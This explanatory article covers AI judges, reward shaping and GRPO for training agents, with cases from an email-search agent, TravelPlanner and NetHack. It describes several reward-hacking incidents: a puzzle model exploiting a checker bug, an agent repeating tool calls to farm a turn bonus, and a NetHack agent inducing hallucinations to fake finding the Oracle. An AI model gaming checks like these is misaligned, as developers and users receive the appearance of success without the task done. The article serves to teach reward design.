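# Using a frontier AI model as the reward model when training agents

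## Rewards, trajectories and AI judges

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make behavior that received a high reward more likely. AI developers use reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and call tools such as a search engine.

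A short program can supply the reward when the task is a sum or a piece of code with tests, but most office work can't be checked this way. For such work, engineers used to write their own scoring formulas and add bonuses for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Increasingly, they ask another AI model to read the attempt and score it. They often choose a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available at the time. A model in this role is called a judge, though some papers call it a verifier or a grader.

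### An agent that searches an inbox

*How to Train Your Agent*, a conference talk (Corbitt, 2025), describes a small and fairly complete case: ART·E, an agent that answers questions such as "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" by looking through someone's email. It has tools for searching the messages, opening one and returning a final answer. The inboxes came from the Enron corpus, about 500,000 real messages that became public through investigations of the company.

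The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. In ART·E it was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's situation as the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action as one more token (a word or part of a word). An agent's situation also includes whatever its tools have returned. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the question, the search terms, the messages that came back, the email the agent opened and the answer it gave.

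Training raised ART·E's success rate on held-out questions from roughly 40% to 96%. OpenAI's o3, the best model the team prompted without training, reached 90%. Corbitt said the project took about $80 of computing time and a week of an experienced engineer's work.

### Why one reward at the end is hard to learn from

ART·E's main reward comes only once, with the final answer. This makes it a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward scores the agent at many steps. Sparse rewards are easier to specify and leave the policy free to find its own methods, but the policy learns slowly from them.

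Part of the problem is that the agent has to succeed before it can learn from success. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the solution's length. If the policy gets each decision right 90% of the time, it succeeds about 35% of the time on a question that takes ten decisions, and about 0.5% of the time on one that takes fifty. Eight attempts at the longer question would include a success only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that a single wrong step ruins the attempt, which is too harsh for email search, where the agent can search again, but success still becomes less likely as the number of decisions grows.

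A successful trajectory may contain two pointless searches and one clever one. The final reward does not distinguish between them, so someone or something still has to work out which steps deserve credit.

### GRPO and a worked example

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with the first step of this, turning raw rewards into a signal. OpenPipe's *ART* (2025), the training library from the team behind the email agent, uses it for multi-step agents. The policy makes several attempts at the same question, something scores each one, and the algorithm compares every attempt with the others in its group. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, the advantage is

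$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std"; every advantage worked out below uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by *G* − 1. An earlier algorithm, PPO, usually needed a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO uses the group's average as its yardstick instead, which saves that network but calls for many attempts per question. DeepSeek sampled 64.

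If the policy makes eight attempts at the question about Sherry's move and one finds the right date, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875, and dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.354. The successful attempt's reward is 0.875 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. Each failure's advantage is about −0.35. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token the policy wrote in the successful attempt and lowers it for tokens in the failed attempts. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

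The same arithmetic for other outcomes in a group of eight:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations typically add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always fails or almost always gets right, as the rows in between show.

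GRPO does little to assign credit within a trajectory. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even tokens in pointless searches, so only averaging over many attempts separates useful steps from useless ones. DeepSeek also tried a variant in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This variant needs a reward model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

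### Where the reward comes from

A program that checks the result is the cheapest source of reward and usually the most reliable. It compares a number with the known answer, or runs the tests on a piece of code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such a program needs an answer or a specification to check against. It can also have bugs that let a wrong answer earn a high reward. Corbitt's team trained a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. Around step 40 the reward rose sharply because the model was putting every word into every group and the checker didn't count the words in each group.

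An engineer can also write a function that measures something believed to go with success, such as the distance a robot has covered or the number of turns an agent took. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

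A reward model is a separate network that learns from human choices to predict which of two behaviours people would prefer. It can score things no formula captures, but its scores are based only on its training data. Corbitt trained one on Hacker News headlines and their upvotes, then used its scores to train a policy to write headlines. After about 1,200 steps, the policy gave every article the same title, about Google laying off 80% of its workforce.

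He fixed this with a judge that read the headline alongside the article and looked for unsupported claims. Such a judge is the fourth source, and it is attractive because the engineer writes instructions in ordinary language and doesn't have to train a scorer. Liu and colleagues also report that models that are better at solving problems tend to be better at judging answers, especially in maths and coding. This favours using the strongest model one can afford, although a judge that writes out its reasoning is slower to run than a network that outputs a single number.

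ART·E used a judge for its main reward, and the team did a lot of preparation to make judging easy. They gave batches of 20 emails to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it for questions a user might plausibly ask about them, with answers. A filter removed the unrealistic questions, leaving a few thousand, each with a reference answer. During training, the judge saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decided whether the agent was right. The team still had to adjust how much difference in wording or content the judge should tolerate.

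### History: from human feedback to AI feedback

Judges of this kind descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. People found comparing easier than giving an absolute score, at least in some domains. A network then learned a reward for each moment of play such that

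$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where *R* is the reward summed over a clip. A lead of one point means that people should prefer that clip about 73% of the time. Having people score everything the agent did would have cost far too much. With the learned reward standing in for them, they had to look at less than 1% of it, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

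*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. A reward model was trained on the rankings and then used to train GPT-3 with reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

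Human comparisons were the expensive part. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced them with AI comparisons for one purpose, teaching a model to avoid harmful answers. The Anthropic team gave a language model two answers and a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked it in a multiple-choice question which answer was less harmful. The probabilities that the model assigned to the options became the label. The team then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The AI's judgments reached the policy only through this preference model.

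*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback at Google. Human raters preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those of an untreated baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried a simpler method, dropping the reward model and having a general model score each answer during training. Current systems derive directly from this method. A reward model trained on the policy's early outputs becomes less accurate as the policy changes, a problem that a prompted model avoids because it isn't trained on those outputs. When the same small model gave the feedback in both versions, raters preferred the direct version's summaries to those of the reward-model version 60%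 of the time.

This substitution changes whose preferences the training follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the work mentioned earlier, describes AI feedback as a proxy for the probability that a human would prefer one answer to another. How much of the proxy's bias carries over into the trained policy is an empirical question.

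### What a judge returns

The plainest output is pass or fail, which ART·E's judge gave. It slots into GRPO as 1 or 0.

A judge can also give an absolute score. With a typical current prompt, reproduced in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes some reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues got a finer score by averaging the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a judge assigns 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1.

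When a judge gives absolute scores, GRPO cancels out uniform harshness or generosity by subtracting the group's mean, but it can magnify small random differences. If seven answers score 7.0 and an equally good eighth happens to score 7.1, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had been the only success in the group.

A judge can rank attempts without a fixed scale. It reads two or more attempts and puts them in order, and the engineer converts the order into numbers. Comparing eight attempts pair by pair takes 28 comparisons, and the order of presentation can sway the result. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two very similar answers only 65% of the time after they swapped the answers' positions. The usual cautious remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order,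 and count a disagreement as a tie.

A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. It is a list of criteria with weights, the judge checks each one, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *m* is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the email agent might give 5 points for the right date, 3 for naming the email it came from and 2 for making no unsupported claims. An answer with the right date, no source and no unsupported claims scores 0.7. The choice of weights matters a lot, because an answer that copies the wrong date from a real email and names that email could still score 0.5 if the judge finds no unsupported claims.

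### When the judge is wrong

When a judge gives pass/fail verdicts, its false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes, and its false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it marks as failures.

An early study by Zheng and colleagues measured something close to the first. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 cases it called an incorrect answer correct. Asking it to reason first cut this to 6, and supplying a reference answer cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Today's frontier models are far better at mathematics, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the benefit of a reference answer is why ART·E's team prepared thousands of them.

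False positives and false negatives have different effects in GRPO. If all eight attempts at a question fail and the judge wrongly passes one, that failure gets an advantage of 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the judge instead misses the only success, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A false negative is worse in a group with other successes, because training then discourages a correct attempt.

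False positives also matter more when the policy succeeds less often. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, about 5% of the attempts it passes are failures when the policy succeeds half the time. When the policy succeeds one time in ten, a third of them are. These figures assume that the judge's errors are random, but a policy in training may learn to produce the kinds of failures that its judge passes.

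### Defining success and guiding the agent towards it

Hand-designed rewards have traditionally both defined success and guided the agent towards it. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues could do both because it scored each moment of play. On some tasks, agents learned faster from it than from the game's own score, and the researchers suggested that human feedback might provide a better-shaped reward. A judge that scores only the finished attempt defines success but gives the agent almost no guidance along the way.

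ART·E shows the split, though imperfectly. The judge decided whether answers were correct, but the team still added roughly eight smaller reward terms by hand. Of the two Corbitt explained, one gave a small bonus for using fewer turns, and the other ranked admitting failure above giving a wrong answer. Both arguably refine the definition of success more than they guide the agent toward it. A bonus for opening the email that contains the answer would be a clearer example of guidance, and it would be easy to write because the dataset records where each answer came from.

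Graded scores help a little. A rubric can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so a group with no successes may still produce some signal. But the score still comes at the end and applies to the whole trajectory.

Such a sparse main reward probably worked for ART·E because its starting model was already decent. At a 40% success rate, all eight attempts would fail less than 2% of the time, though somewhat more often in practice because some questions are harder than others. A policy that starts at 1% would fail all eight about 92% of the time, no matter how good the judge is.

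## Hand-written reward shaping and where it fails

With reward shaping, a policy trains on R + F, where R is the reward for the task itself and F is a bonus the engineer adds for partial progress. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes this design work as slow trial and error that depends on expert knowledge. Some researchers now have language models write the reward code. The work is difficult largely because a bonus that looks sensible can still give the wrong behavior the highest total reward.

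### A bicycle, a boat and an inbox

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle.

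Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a small example. Four positions stand in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point and the move into the goal earns 100, so going straight to the goal from the first position earns 97. Suppose the designer adds a 3-point bonus for every move between positions that goes toward the goal. The direct route now earns 106, but a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat that round trip indefinitely, gaining another point each time.

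The more famous case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and are not directly rewarded for progress around it. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

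DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a failure of reward shaping, with the targets as the bonus. That seems slightly off. In Klassen's version of the bicycle example, there is a proper reward for arriving, so fixing the bonus is enough. The boat agent was trained on the game's score, which did not define success, so removing the reward for circling might have left little reward for finishing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's attempts might have prevented the circling, and an AI judge could supply that kind of feedback today.

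Language-model agents exploit shaping rewards too. ART·E's developers gave partial credit for taking more turns, hoping to encourage exploration, according to a summary in the LLMOps database of the software company ZenML. The policy learned to repeat its last tool call until it hit the turn limit. This is reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better. A small bonus for taking fewer turns worked well. Corbitt reports that the agent first rose to more than six turns per question, then came to use fewer than any of the prompted models. The penalty for wrong answers also worked, and the trained agent invented answers less often than o3.

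### Bonuses that cancel out

A theorem from 1999 separates bonuses that can change the best policy from bonuses that can't. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had the engineer assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is then

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

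where *a* is the action and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With a bonus of this form, any policy that was best before is still best afterwards, and the other way round. The engineer can choose Φ badly and the guarantee still holds.

The reason is that the bonuses telescope. Without discounting, an attempt that passes through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 collects

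$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

and every potential in the middle drops out. With discounting, the bonus at step *t* is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, and the same cancellation leaves

$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

after *T* steps. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the attempt began.

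Klassen gives the proof in terms of Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Shaping changes this value to Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Because the potential Φ(*s*) shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount, the best action stays the same. The identity also holds for policies that are far from optimal, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that shaping preserves the entire ordering of policies by return.

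In the row of positions, suitable potentials are −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus. The direct route earns 106, which is the original 97 plus 9.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the engineer knows more about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy earn the most reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses around any loop must sum to zero.

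Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.3 each time it opens the email that contains the answer. It can get 3 points by opening that email ten times, without answering the question. In the potential-based version, Φ is 0.3 once the agent has opened the email and returns to 0 when the attempt ends. The first opening adds 0.3 to the agent's reward, later openings add nothing, and the 0.3 is subtracted at the end.

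Giving the plain bonus only once would stop the repeated openings but would not satisfy the theorem, because an agent that opened the right email and then answered wrongly would keep its 0.3. For a language model, a plain bonus differs from the shaping the theorem allows only in that it isn't taken back at the end. The state includes all the text so far, so it never recurs, and the bonus collected so far can serve as the potential. Any undiscounted bonus that depends on the text is therefore a difference of potentials, and the guarantee fails only because the potential isn't zero at the end.

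Although the bonuses always cancel, they help algorithms that learn estimates of Q as they go. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with its estimates set according to the potential. The closer the potential is to each state's true value, the less the learner has left to learn. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues placed an agent on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential.

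### What happens under GRPO

GRPO keeps no such estimates, so there is nothing to give a head start to. The consequence is stronger than that, and it follows from a short derivation that combines the 1999 theorem with GRPO's formula. Let attempt *i* earn a task reward of *r*ᵢ, and add a potential-based bonus with γ = 1. The attempt's total becomes

$$r_i' = r_i + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = r_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

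All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so Φ(*s*₀) is the same for each of them. The bonus therefore shifts every attempt's reward and the group's mean by the same constant, leaving each attempt's distance from the mean and the standard deviation unchanged. The advantages and the policy update are the same as they would be without the bonus.

The derivation needs four conditions:

- Rewards are not discounted, which Yang and colleagues describe as the usual choice for language models.
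- Every attempt finishes in a state with zero potential, including attempts that run into a length limit.
- The attempts in a group share a starting state.
- The algorithm computes one advantage per attempt from its total reward.

DeepSeek's variant that scores each step does not meet the last condition. If an algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards still to come, that sum (before any normalisation) is *r*ᵢ − Φ(*s*ₜ). Because Φ(*s*ₜ) differs from attempt to attempt, the bonus no longer cancels.

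A bonus that has any effect on whole-trajectory GRPO must raise some attempts' totals relative to others, which changes what training rewards. Suppose one of eight attempts answers the email question correctly, and that attempt and four of the failures opened the right email. With the potential-based bonus, the success still gets an advantage of 2.47 and every failure gets −0.35. With a plain bonus of 0.3, given once per attempt, the success gets 2.32, the failures that found the email get −0.03, and the failures that never found it get −0.73. Most engineers would choose this more informative signal, but it also rewards a wrong answer more if the agent opened the right email first.

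Even a small bonus can strongly affect training, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group of attempts, which magnifies small differences between attempts that otherwise score the same. If all eight attempts fail and five of them opened the email, those five get an advantage of 0.72 and the other three get −1.21. These values are practically the same whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.01. The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. An agent that is right 96% of the time produces many groups with eight correct answers, and in those groups a tiny bonus for fewer turns would determine the entire advantage. This may partly explain why ART·E learned to use so few turns, if its training used this normalisation.

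### Four rewards for planning a trip

Two sets of experiments with language-model agents measure how much partial credit helps when the rules are good. Both use TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark from Ohio State University. The agent receives a request, such as to plan a seven-day trip for two from Albuquerque to three cities in Texas on a $5,000 budget, with smoking allowed in the rooms and preferably no flights. It searches a local database of almost four million records, including flights, hotels and restaurants, and then writes an itinerary.

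A program checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules, for example that the hotel exists, no restaurant appears twice and the booking meets the hotel's minimum stay. It also checks up to five kinds of hard constraint from the request, such as the budget or room type. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check. GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, produced a successful plan for 21.2% of the test requests.

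*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards built from these checks. The third column gives the score of a plan that breaks one commonsense rule but meets every hard constraint.

| Reward | What it adds up | One error | Perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | Share of commonsense rules met, share of hard constraints met, and 1 point each for all commonsense rules, all hard constraints and full success | 2.875 | 5 |
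| MACRO | Only the three 1-point terms | 1 | 3 |
| SUCCESS | Only the point for full success | 0 | 1 |
| CURRICULUM | SUM for two passes through the training data, MACRO for two, SUCCESS for the last | varies | varies |

All four come after the final answer, so none scores the agent step by step. The researchers call SUM "dense" because it gives partial credit. The scoring also relies partly on AI, because the agent writes its plan in prose and a DeepSeek model converts it into a structured form that the program can read.

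The staged scheme comes from a LinkedIn study, *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). *Planner-R1* states that all the weightings keep the same optimal policy. This is true in a narrow sense, because every request has at least one valid plan, and a policy that always finds one gets the maximum reward under any weighting. But the terms are not potential-based, and they can reverse the order of imperfect policies. A policy that meets every commonsense rule and four of five hard constraints never succeeds, yet it averages 2.8 under SUM. A policy that succeeds three times in ten and otherwise produces unreadable output averages 1.5. The second policy scores higher under SUCCESS, and most travellers would probably prefer it too.

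### How much partial credit helped

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first taught each model to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories from a much larger DeepSeek model and then ran GRPO on about 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight attempts at each. They tested the trained models on 1,000 new travel requests and on seven sets of factual questions that the agent could answer by searching Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of successful plans and, after the slash, the average accuracy on the factual questions.

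| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| + SUM | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| + MACRO | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| + SUCCESS | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| + CURRICULUM | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

CURRICULUM worked best for the two smaller models on travel planning, and SUM worked best for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that a stronger model can use detailed feedback directly, and that rewarding only success is suboptimal at every size.

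The ranking is real, but the margins are small. SUCCESS trails the best reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, while reinforcement learning with any of the four rewards added between 23 and 43 points. With 1,000 requests, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. The paper also reports only one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. That variation could be large, because when Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model five times on the success-only reward, the 95% confidence interval was 14 points either side of the average.

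Other choices mattered at least as much as the reward. For the 1.5B model, replacing GRPO with ARPO, which branches into new attempts where the policy is uncertain, raised success under MACRO from 30.1% to 37.5%. For the 7B model trained with SUM, the same change lowered success from 62.8% to 58.3%. The mix of training tasks had an even larger effect. The 3B model reached 49.9% when trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when trained on hard ones alone, even though CURRICULUM gave partial credit in both cases.

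Zhu and colleagues found a much bigger difference between rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters for 500 steps each, without the imitation stage. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Reward | 8B success (%) | 32B success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full partial credit (as SUM) | 39.9 ± 4 | 42.3 ± 8 |
| Whole categories (as MACRO) | 13.3 ± 23 | 44.1 ± 9 |
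| Success only | 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14 |
| Staged | 27.1 ± 13 | 47.0 ± 7 |

All five 8B runs collapsed with the success-only reward, and three of five collapsed with the category reward. The 32B model did not collapse with any of the rewards, and its results did not differ by a statistically significant amount between them.

Each model's starting success rate probably explains this better than its size, since a 1.5B model learned from the success-only reward in the other study. The untrained 8B model produced no valid plans, so every attempt in a group would have earned zero. The 32B model succeeded 0.6% of the time. If all requests were equally hard, about 5% of its groups of eight would contain at least one success, which was apparently enough for it to learn. After imitation, the 1.5B model succeeded 6.9% of the time, and roughly 44% of its groups would contain a success. The two studies differ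 in models, training data and output format, so this comparison is only suggestive. The explanation is also consistent with ART·E, which started from a fairly capable model and, according to ZenML, did not train faster with intermediate rewards.

Performance outside travel planning is harder to interpret. With SUM, the 7B model's accuracy on the factual questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overly dense, task-specific rewards. But the success-only reward also lowered it, to 38.7%, and MACRO, which is between the two in density, raised it slightly to 42.9%, so density alone can't explain the pattern. Of the four rewards, CURRICULUM gave the 3B model its best factual score and the 1.5B model its worst. Zhu and colleagues tested their partial-credit models on other planning, instruction-following and customer-service tasks and found mostly equal or better results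 after 2,000 steps. After 3,000 steps, the 8B model had declined on two of seven measures.

For a policy that starts with no successes, hand-written partial credit can determine whether training works at all. It can also save computation. In longer runs with partial credit, the 8B model peaked at 56.4%, compared with 56.9% for the 32B model, and reached 90% of the larger model's peak with about 3.5 times less computation. For a policy that already succeeds occasionally, partial credit improved on a plain success reward by a few points at most, and training the model to imitate successful attempts may provide much of the same benefit.

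TravelPlanner is also a favorable case for hand-written rewards. Its partial scores measure parts of success itself, so a policy that pursues them does at least part of the job, unlike the circling bicycle. The program can also check every part, because all the permitted hotels and restaurants are in the database. Nobody could write such a check for a request for a relaxing week that a traveller's parents would enjoy. A judge could score that trip and give partial credit, but GRPO's arithmetic is the same whether a program or a judge awards the bonus. If a judge's points for progress change the advantages, they become part of the goal, along with any mistakes the judge makes in awarding them.

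## NetHack: a language model's preferences as a step-by-step reward

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects equipment. The dungeon is different in each game, and a player whose character dies has to start over. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used a language model, Llama 2, to award an agent points for progress in the game. Llama 2 is long out of date, but *Motif* is still a useful early example because the model's judgments guided the agent throughout the game.

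The NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game for AI research, includes tasks with very sparse rewards. In one, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the fourth level of the dungeon and nothing before that. In another, it gets 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. A beginner almost never gets that far. The game's own score is denser, since it rises when the agent kills a monster or reaches a new level.

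### From pairs of messages to a reward

NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million screens from agents at various stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs from them. They gave the messages in each pair to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and prompted it to prefer agents that raise the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Llama 2 described the game and explained what each message meant, then chose one message or neither.

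Llama 2's reasoning was not always sound. In one example, it preferred a message about "a staircase up" to one about solid stone, reasoning that a staircase might let the agent go deeper. A staircase up leads back towards the surface, but the paper presents this preference as a sign of foresight.

A small network then learned to give each message a number, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices. It reads only the message, so the same words get the same number anywhere in the dungeon. The researchers discarded the lower half of the numbers as too noisy and made the reward shrink with repetition:

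$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

Here *r*(*m*) is the network's number for message *m*, and *N*(*m*) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. If killing a newt is worth 1 point the first time, it is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, and the total never exceeds about 1.2. Without the count, agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking out armor and weapons that they could not use in their version of the game. The count limits such loops, but Motif doesn't subtract the points at the end, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

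The small network provides the agent's reward because Llama 2 would be far too slow. In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 72 GPU-hours to compare 100,000 pairs. At that rate, the whole dataset takes about 360 GPU-hours. The agent then plays for 2 billion steps. Running one comparison per step would take 1.4 million GPU-hours, and even comparing only the screens with messages would take at least 140,000. With the small network, the game runs at about 20,000 steps a second and training takes little more than a day.

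### Playing with and without the game's reward

The agents trained with PPO, which can make use of points at individual steps. The table compares three versions.

| Task | Game's reward only | Language model's reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the game score | Lowest score | Higher | Highest |
| Reach level 3 or 4 | No successes | Some successes | More successes |
| Find the Oracle | No successes | No successes | About 30% |

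The first row is surprising because an agent that never received the score scored higher than an agent trained only on the score. The score-only agent rushed downstairs and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences played more cautiously, killed more monsters and survived longer. Those preferences also rewarded events that tend to come before something useful, such as opening a door, so the agent did not have to discover the connection. The score-only agent killed its own pet in 99% of games, partly because the game awards points for it. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in 33%, although this varied a lot between runs.

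The agent had slightly more help than "language model's reward only" suggests. The prompt listed ways to score, and the screens came from agents that had trained on the score. Removing the hints from the prompt lowered performance, but the agent still played well. Excluding better-than-mediocre games from the data did little harm until only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) later removed the need for a dataset collected in advance. Its system, ONI, sends messages to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while the agent keeps playing without waiting for the answers. The model labelled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps, or 0.04% of what the agent saw. ONI matched Motif's performance. ONI's simplest version stores whether the model labelled a message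 helpful and gives no reward for messages it hasn't labelled yet.

### Changing the prompt

An engineer can redirect Motif by editing a sentence in its prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, a prompt to prefer gold made the agent collect 106% more gold, a prompt to prefer combat raised kills by 150%, and a prompt to prefer going downstairs raised descents by only 17%. The combat prompt also made the reward model favor attacking the pet, which it had rated among the worst actions under the default prompt.

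Besides these deliberate changes, Klissarov and colleagues tried a new wording that meant nearly the same as the original. For example, they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. The new wording did not significantly change the game score, but it completely changed the agent's behavior in the Oracle task.

### The hallucinated Oracle

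With the original prompt, the agent that received both rewards found the Oracle in about 30% of games. No earlier system had made progress on this task without human demonstrations. The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level.

D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, explains how this was possible. The program that checks for success looks only at the symbols on the screen. If the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's, the agent has succeeded. The agent had learned to produce this picture without making the journey:

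1. It runs in circles on the first level, surviving for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the yellow mold and eats the corpse, which causes hallucinations. From then on, the game displays monsters as random other creatures.
3. It lets a monster come close and, contrary to its usual behavior, does not attack.
4. If it survives long enough, the game displays the monster as the Oracle and the program records a success.

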